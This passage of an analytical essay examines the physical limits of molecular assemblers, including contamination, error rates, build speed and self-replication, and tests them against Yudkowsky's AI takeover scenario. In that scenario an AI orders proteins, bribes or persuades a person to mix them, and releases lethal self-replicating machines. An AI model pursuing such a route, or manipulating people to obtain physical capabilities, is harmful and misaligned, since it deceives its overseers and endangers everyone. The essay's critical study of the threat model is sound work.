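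The rotor is also more like a cell's machinery than it looks, because it relies on thermal motion to bring molecules to its pockets. If the wanted molecule is present at one millimole per litre and sticks as soon as it touches a pocket, a pocket fills in about a microsecond on average, but filling all but one in a million takes about 14 microseconds.

In water, a pocket that lacks the wanted molecule contains water, which the rotor would carry inside. Water and oxygen are small enough to fit in almost any pocket made for a larger molecule, so the wanted molecule has to bind tightly enough to keep them out by occupying the space itself. To fill all but one pocket in a million at that concentration, it must bind as strongly as many drugs bind to their targets. The rod then has to supply something like 20 kT to push it out, about as much as one ATP molecule provides.

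Several rotors in a row could do better. If each let through one unwanted molecule for every 10,000 wanted ones, three would reduce contamination to one in a trillion. As with the ribosome's two checks, the reductions multiply only if the rejected molecules have somewhere to go. Water that got past the first rotor would otherwise build up in the space before the second, so each space needs its own way to remove waste, which takes energy.

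### How much leakage is too much

No machine needs the 100 percent that Jones asked for. One reader of his post suggested "6 sigma" instead, which in industry usually means 3.4 failures per million. Whether that is enough depends on how a contaminant reaches the workpiece.

If the machinery delivers a wrong molecule directly to a tool, the operation will probably be faulty. The supply then has to be as pure as the target error rate requires, which for Drexler's minimal assembler means at most one wrong molecule in 100 million. Six sigma would allow about 340 times that many, while the three rotors in a row would easily meet that limit. Even three rotors would be too few for an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

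A molecule that leaks in and drifts around is different, because it may never hit anything important. A single water molecule in a cubic micrometre of otherwise empty space amounts to a pressure of about 0.004 pascals, about 40,000 times the usual upper limit for ultra-high vacuum. It strikes any particular atomic site about 15 times a second. If the molecule stayed free, it alone would cause an error in about one in 70,000 exposures for an arm that exposes a reactive site for a microsecond at a time.

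But vacuum engineers have long used getters, materials that permanently capture gas molecules. If a getter covers one percent of the walls and captures every molecule that hits it, a stray molecule stays free for about 100 bounces, or a tenth of a microsecond. Its chance of hitting the one exposed site before then is about one in 600,000. The next table applies this estimate to an arm that performs a million operations a second, and assumes that the getter can hold ten molecules per square nanometre.

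| Target error rate | Leakage that would use up the whole error allowance | Time until the getter is full |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 6,000 molecules a second | under 2 minutes |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | one molecule every 28 minutes | about 30 years |

For the minimal assembler, the getter's capacity is the tighter limit. If the getter has to last a year, the machine can let in only about one stray molecule every 50 seconds. Having a hundred exposed sites instead of one would cut the leakage figures in the table a hundredfold.

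These rates are low but not absurd. A leak is most likely at the seam between the rotor and the wall. Suppose that seam has a hundred places where a water molecule might squeeze through, and that water molecules push against each one ten trillion times a second. To let in only one molecule a minute, the seam needs an energy barrier of about 39 kT, little more than a quarter of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. Two hydrogen-covered diamond surfaces in close contact over a width of several atoms might well provide that barrier, unless the rotor wobbles enough to open a gap of 0.3 nanometres. Settling the matter requires a design that specifies the atoms, so Jones was right to ask for one.

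The difficulty also depends heavily on where the machine operates. A medical device in the blood would face thousands of kinds of molecules, while a factory could sit in a laboratory vacuum chamber and receive a purified gas. Another of Jones's readers noted that ordinary filters might purify the feed before it reached the molecular machinery. Some existing filters are extremely selective, such as palladium membranes, which let through almost nothing but hydrogen because hydrogen dissolves in the metal as single atoms.

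Freitas and Merkle likewise wrote that most manufactured objects are made in a controlled environment unlike the one where people use them. Jones had argued that rigid machines would have practically no economic importance if they worked only in a vacuum at low temperatures. That may be true of medical robots, but not necessarily of factories. Chip-makers, for example, carry out many steps in vacuum chambers, and the finished chips work in everyday conditions.

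Products have to leave as well. An airlock that opens and closes in air traps about 24 million gas molecules per cubic micrometre, and one that does so in water traps about 33 billion molecules. Pumping these out after every delivery would be slow and would risk contaminating the interior. A factory that makes one large object could instead open only once, after the object is finished, the tools have stopped and hydrogen covers every reactive surface. A factory that makes a continuous rod could push it out through a close-fitting hole, so that the rod itself blocks the opening, but the rod would have to slide through a seam as tight as the rotor's.

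## What the limits mean for how fast an AI could build molecular machines

Some accounts of AI takeover depend on machines like Drexler's. The best known is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. There they form a simple factory, which builds more advanced machinery and eventually "diamondoid bacteria, that replicate with solar power and atmospheric CHON" (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). These bacteria spread around the world on high-altitude winds, get into people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

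"Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's own phrase, not a technical term. He presents the story as the least that a very capable AI could do, and his wider argument does not depend on it. But the idea that everyone could die without warning does depend on something like it, because an AI that needed years of laboratory work would give people time to notice.

### What the scenario needs

The machines would have to place atoms accurately, work fast, run warm and copy themselves until there were trillions of them. Cells already do the last three, but with soft materials. CBN's microscopes place carbon fairly accurately, but slowly and at 4 K. Nobody has built a machine that does all four in diamond.

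Raw materials and energy do not seem to be the obstacle. If the 20 million atoms of Drexler's minimal assembler were all carbon, the carbon dioxide in a cube of ordinary air about 12 micrometres wide would supply them. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, allows 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each atom placed, including friction and computing. At that rate, 5 percent of the sunlight falling on a square 100 nanometres wide could supply the energy for a whole copy in under seven minutes. Splitting the carbon dioxide would add less than a tenth to the energy needed per atom.

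The published designs do not run on air and sunlight. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes it, Drexler's minimal assembler floats in a liquid full of specially made molecules, and pressure pulses from outside control its every movement. It produces more waste than product, and Drexler gives no method for separating a finished copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's clean interior. A free-living version would need its own chemical plant, power supply and controller, which would increase the number of atoms and the number of parts to design.

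### How errors add up

If each step fails with probability ε, and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing N steps without a mistake is

P = (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ exp(−Nε)

where the approximation holds for small ε. CBN's team placed single carbon pairs correctly 93 percent of the time. At that rate, half of all attempts would fail within ten steps. A structure with four million steps, one for each atom in Drexler's arm, needs an error rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ for an even chance of being flawless. That is about 400,000 times lower than the measured rate.

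| Errors per step | Steps for an even chance of no error | Chance of 4 million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | 10 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 67% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 96% |

CBN's errors at 4 K probably have causes other than heat, such as poor aim. If heat caused them, cutting the error rate by a factor of 400,000 would be easy, because it would take only another 13 kT of energy difference between the right and wrong outcomes. At room temperature, 13 kT is less than a tenth of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond, and at 4 K it is 75 times smaller still. A larger energy difference would not suppress errors from causes like poor aim in the same way.

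### Finding, repairing and tolerating mistakes

If the builder could detect and undo every failure, a tool that works 93 percent of the time could build a structure of any size. Four million steps would take about 4.3 million attempts.

Inspection would still miss some failures. For an even chance of a flawless structure, it could miss only about one in 430,000. Three separate inspections that each missed one in a hundred would do better than that, provided they didn't all miss the same kinds of failure.

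The builder must also be able to repair nearly every failure it finds. Another tool might be able to put back a hydrogen atom that CBN's tool removed by mistake. But eleven of the failures Cowie and colleagues recorded left features that the team saw only once and could not explain. An AI cannot plan a repair until it knows which atoms are there, so it would need better images or better simulations of what it sees.

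Another approach is to build small blocks, test them and throw away the bad ones. With blocks of 1,000 atoms, an error rate of one in 10,000 per atom would spoil only about a tenth of the blocks. The arm would need 4,000 good blocks, and each join would need an error rate below about one in 6,000. That is much easier to reach than one in six million for every atom, but the approach requires a reliable test for each block and a way to join blocks without trapping dirt or leaving gaps. At CBN's present error rate, it would not help, because practically every block would be faulty.

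Some mistakes matter more than others. Phoenix considers an assembler designed by Merkle, which has a wall made of a single graphite sheet of 25 million atoms. One missing atom could let in contaminants that ruin the work inside. A misplaced atom deep in a solid strut might do no harm once the strut was finished, but it would probably spoil later steps next to it. If only one site in a hundred were critical, the arm could tolerate an error rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 4,000 times lower than the experiments have achieved.

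Large systems can also include spare units. Phoenix's proposed factory has stages with nine units where eight are enough. He estimates that background radiation would disable a unit 200 nanometres wide about once in 4,000 years, so the chance that at least one of eight units fails within a year is about one in 500. A stage with a spare stops working only if two or more of its nine units fail, and the chance of that within a year is about two in a million, as long as one particle does not hit several neighbours at once. The spare adds 12.5 percent to the mass.

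A factory that can already make thousands of identical units can easily make spares. Spares would help little with the first assembler, which would have to come from some slower process.

### How long the work takes

Mature designs are extremely fast in theory. Phoenix cites a calculation by Merkle that his assembler would place a billion atoms in 28 hours, or about 10,000 a second.

In the main text of their paper, Cowie and colleagues don't say how long each placement took. Each placement needs several images, and a careful STM image often takes minutes, so one placement an hour is a reasonable guess.

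| Operations | Basis for the rate | Time for 4 million operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | Guess for a present-day microscope | 460 years |
| 1 a minute | Guess for an automated microscope | 7.6 years |
| 1 a second | For comparison only | 46 days |
| 200 a second | Drexler's minimal assembler | 5.6 hours |
| 10,000 a second | Merkle's assembler | 7 minutes |
| 1 million a second | Drexler's arm | 4 seconds |

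The slower assemblers are slow because of their control methods. The minimal assembler takes ten million tiny actuator steps a second, and each operation uses about 50,000 of them. According to Phoenix, Merkle calculated that his assembler's mechanism could run ten times faster if it weren't limited by the time pressure pulses take to travel through liquid.

The high speeds in the table are for very small machines. Drexler's arm can work quickly because it is so small and stiff that it vibrates about five billion times a second. A microscope's scanner is hundreds of thousands of times longer and typically vibrates a few thousand times a second, so it could not make a million separate placements a second. An AI would therefore have to build its first arm at microscope speed, or by another process such as self-assembly, before it could work at the speeds Drexler calculated.

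A slow build also has to stay intact until it is finished. Cowie and colleagues saw no change in their carbon pairs over days to weeks at 4 K. At one operation an hour, three weeks allows only about 500 operations. The pairs may well last much longer, but a build lasting years would expose every unfinished surface to stray molecules throughout that time.

### What parallel arms gain

A thousand microscopes, each making one placement an hour, could perform four million operations in about five and a half months. But they could not all reach the same workpiece, so they would have to make separate pieces for another machine to join. Adding microscopes would not improve accuracy either, so a thousand with a 7 percent error rate would produce faulty pieces a thousand times as fast as one.

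Even fast arms would have to work in enormous numbers to build anything visible. Phoenix points out that one fabricator placing a million atoms a second would take over a billion years to build a gram. Building it in a day would take nearly 600 billion fabricators, which is why these proposals rely on machines that copy themselves.

Drexler expected his minimal assembler to copy itself once a day. At that rate, one assembler would become a gram of assemblers in 51 days and a tonne in 71, if every copy worked and made more copies.

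Errors can stop this growth. The next table assumes that any error ruins a copy but leaves the parent working. The first row is the ideal case.

| Errors per operation | Share of copies that work | Time to a gram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 82% | 59 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 14% | 280 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 500 million | tens of millions of years |

Merkle's assembler tolerates fewer errors because it makes two copies and then destroys itself to release them. If fewer than half of the copies work, the population shrinks. Each copy has about half a billion atoms, so the error rate per atom must be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Phoenix similarly concluded that the design probably needs an error rate of around one in a billion.

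Phoenix also worked out how to get from one fabricator to a tabletop factory. The process takes about 60 devices, each twice as large as the one before, and 250 to 300 production cycles. He estimates three hours per cycle, a figure he calls "plausible, though not defensible", which gives a total of about 40 days. The finished factory would make 4 kilograms of product every three hours and give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, so it would need liquid cooling throughout.

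The 40 days cover only fabrication, and only if every design works the first time. If each of the 60 devices needed a week of debugging, debugging alone would take more than a year. Phoenix expects it to go fairly fast because a new version would take only hours to build and most of the larger devices repeat the same plan. His argument is reasonable, and it means experiments would slow an AI down much less once it had a working fabricator. But his paper starts from a working fabricator and does not estimate how long it would take to develop one.

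### What better design can change

A more capable designer can avoid many of the problems in earlier sections, but some physical limits would remain.

| Problem | What a designer can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal noise | Stiffness, shape and temperature | kT at the chosen temperature |
| Adhesion | Contact area, gaps and coatings | Attraction between nearby surfaces |
| Wrong reactions | The tool, the target and the approach | Side reactions that nobody predicted |
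| Faulty parts | Inspection, repair and spares | Radiation damage and hidden faults |
| Unfamiliar surfaces | The number and quality of instruments | The need to measure them |

None of these remaining limits makes a molecular machine impossible. The need for measurement limits speed the most, because the designer can work only as fast as real instruments allow. Quantum mechanics can in principle predict how a known arrangement of atoms behaves, but no calculation can determine which atoms are on a particular sample after heating, handling and exposure to stray gas.

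Very low error rates are also slow to measure. If a process runs N times without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that a tool meets the limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ would therefore take about 17 million flawless operations. That is about 2,000 years at one operation an hour, 200 days at one a second, and 17 seconds at a million a second.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI much smarter than people would need less evidence than they do. In theory, each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, and he thinks this limit leaves a lot of room for improvement. It does when an experiment produces rich data, such as an image or a force curve. But a placement that succeeds as expected gives almost no information about an error that happens once in ten million attempts,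 however intelligent the AI is.

A clever designer could measure the tool's stiffness and the forces near the wrong site, then calculate the error rate as Drexler did, instead of counting rare failures one by one. This method works well for known causes of error but leaves out unknown ones, and the eleven unexplained results in CBN's experiments suggest that some causes are still unknown.

### AI at the microscope

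AI can also help with the measurements. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to interpret microscope images, restore damaged tips and position atoms. Some of this already happens. In 2020, a group in Germany trained a program to pull single molecules off a silver surface with a microscope tip, and in 2022 a group in Finland trained one to drag silver atoms to chosen places. Both programs learned by trial and error on real instruments at very low temperatures. Moving atoms and molecules on a metal is easier than bonding carbon to a chosen site, but both require the same skills in aiming and recognising what has happened.

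Automation could save a lot of time, because a program can run all night and may not need a full image after every approach. In CBN's experiments, the tool's apparent height changes when it reacts, so a program could check the height at one point and take an image only after a change. If this cut the time to a minute per placement, a hundred instruments could make about four million placements in a month.

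Other delays would remain. Each instrument needs clean samples, an ultra-high vacuum, liquid helium and a fresh tool for every placement. Somebody has to make the tools, load the samples and find out why an experiment has stopped working. Robots could do much of this work, but an AI would first have to get them built by ordinary means.

Diamond is an awkward material for such experiments. Moriarty's group began a project on it in 2008, got only a few poorly resolved AFM images in ten months, and then switched to silicon. On silicon, operators can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. CBN's method avoids this problem by using silicon and a large supply of identical molecular tools. A better approach can therefore remove a seemingly serious practical obstacle,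 though in this case it took well over a decade.

### How long the first machine would take

Yudkowsky argues that detailed analysis has shown what nanotechnology could physically do, and that a sufficiently capable AI would "not find it difficult" to achieve this. The calculations in *Nanosystems* give some support to the claim about physics but not to the claim about difficulty, which also assumes that the AI could find a working route with few experiments.

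His best evidence for that assumption is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold. He recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict folding without enormous computers. They were wrong, which is a good reason not to assume that molecular design requires solving the quantum equations exactly. However, AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. No similar dataset exists for tools that build diamond. CBN's papers report several hundred reactions, nearly all on silicon.

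Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could not practise by failing to build nanotechnology a million times, because this would cost too much. He expects it to apply what it has learned from other problems. Some failures would do it no harm, since a beaker of proteins that does nothing would not alarm anybody. But each attempt takes time, and if ordering, mixing and testing took ten days, a hundred successive rounds would take nearly three years. The AI could reduce the number of rounds by testing thousands of designs in each, but every round would still take ten days.

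The step from proteins to diamond is the least developed part of the scenario, because proteins work in water and diamond-building tools cannot. Drexler's minimal assembler deals with this by taking in molecules that are stable in liquid and making them reactive only inside a sealed, helium-filled chamber. A protein factory would have to build that chamber, and the first machinery inside it, with gentler chemistry. Drexler and Jones both favour starting with soft machines, but nobody has published a complete design for the transition. An AI might find one quickly, but the physics gives no reason to expect that it would or wouldn't.

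A computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials reviewed Yudkowsky's scenario in 2023 and guessed that diamond-building factories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. The physicist expected AI to speed up the research, but thought that deliveries, sample preparation and contaminated experiments would still slow it down. The review looked mainly at the next decade and assumed no sudden leap in AI capability, so it does not directly contradict Yudkowsky, who assumes such an AI already exists. Some readers objected that the problems that slowed human researchers might not slow a much more capable AI, and that only physical obstacles would apply to both.

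This objection is partly right. No law of physics sets how long it takes to deliver or prepare a sample, and enough money and automation could shorten both. The sixty-year estimate also extrapolates from a period when hardly anyone was working on the problem. But slow instruments limit how fast any designer can discover unexpected reactions or test for rare errors. A more intelligent designer could speed this up mainly by choosing better experiments and improving the instruments.

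Asked about the same scenario in 2023, Moriarty said it was a very long way off. He pointed out that after 33 years of moving atoms with probes, nobody had assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure, and that picking up and releasing atoms routinely was much harder than sliding them around. CBN has since made one kind of release fairly routine, and its carbon chains are a small step towards building off the surface. His judgement is good evidence about how hard the work is for people with present instruments, but weaker evidence about an AI that could run thousands of experiments at once, and he did not base it on a physical limit.

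Jones gave a different reason for doubting rapid production in his interview with GiveWell. He said that the price of anything a nanofactory made would have to cover the cost of developing it, as the price of a transistor does, so he doubted that such factories could make weapons quickly and cheaply. But an AI trying to take over would not have to recover development costs as a company does, and once a machine could copy itself, each further copy would cost little more than materials and energy. Jones also gave a stronger reason, which is that many steps lie between present technology and self-copying factories, and researchers have very little idea what they are. He blamed slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science, and estimated that about £1 billion had probably gone into scanning tunnelling microscopy.

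Drexler's speed figures are for machines that already work, so they can't be used to estimate how long the first one would take to develop. In 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler had been giving 2015 as a rough date for molecular nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky himself guessed 2010 at the latest. Both dates passed without anyone building a diamondoid bearing. These forecasts show how badly people can misjudge the time needed to build a machine, even when they have calculated in detail how it would perform. They were about human researchers, though, so their failure doesn't show that an AI would be slow.
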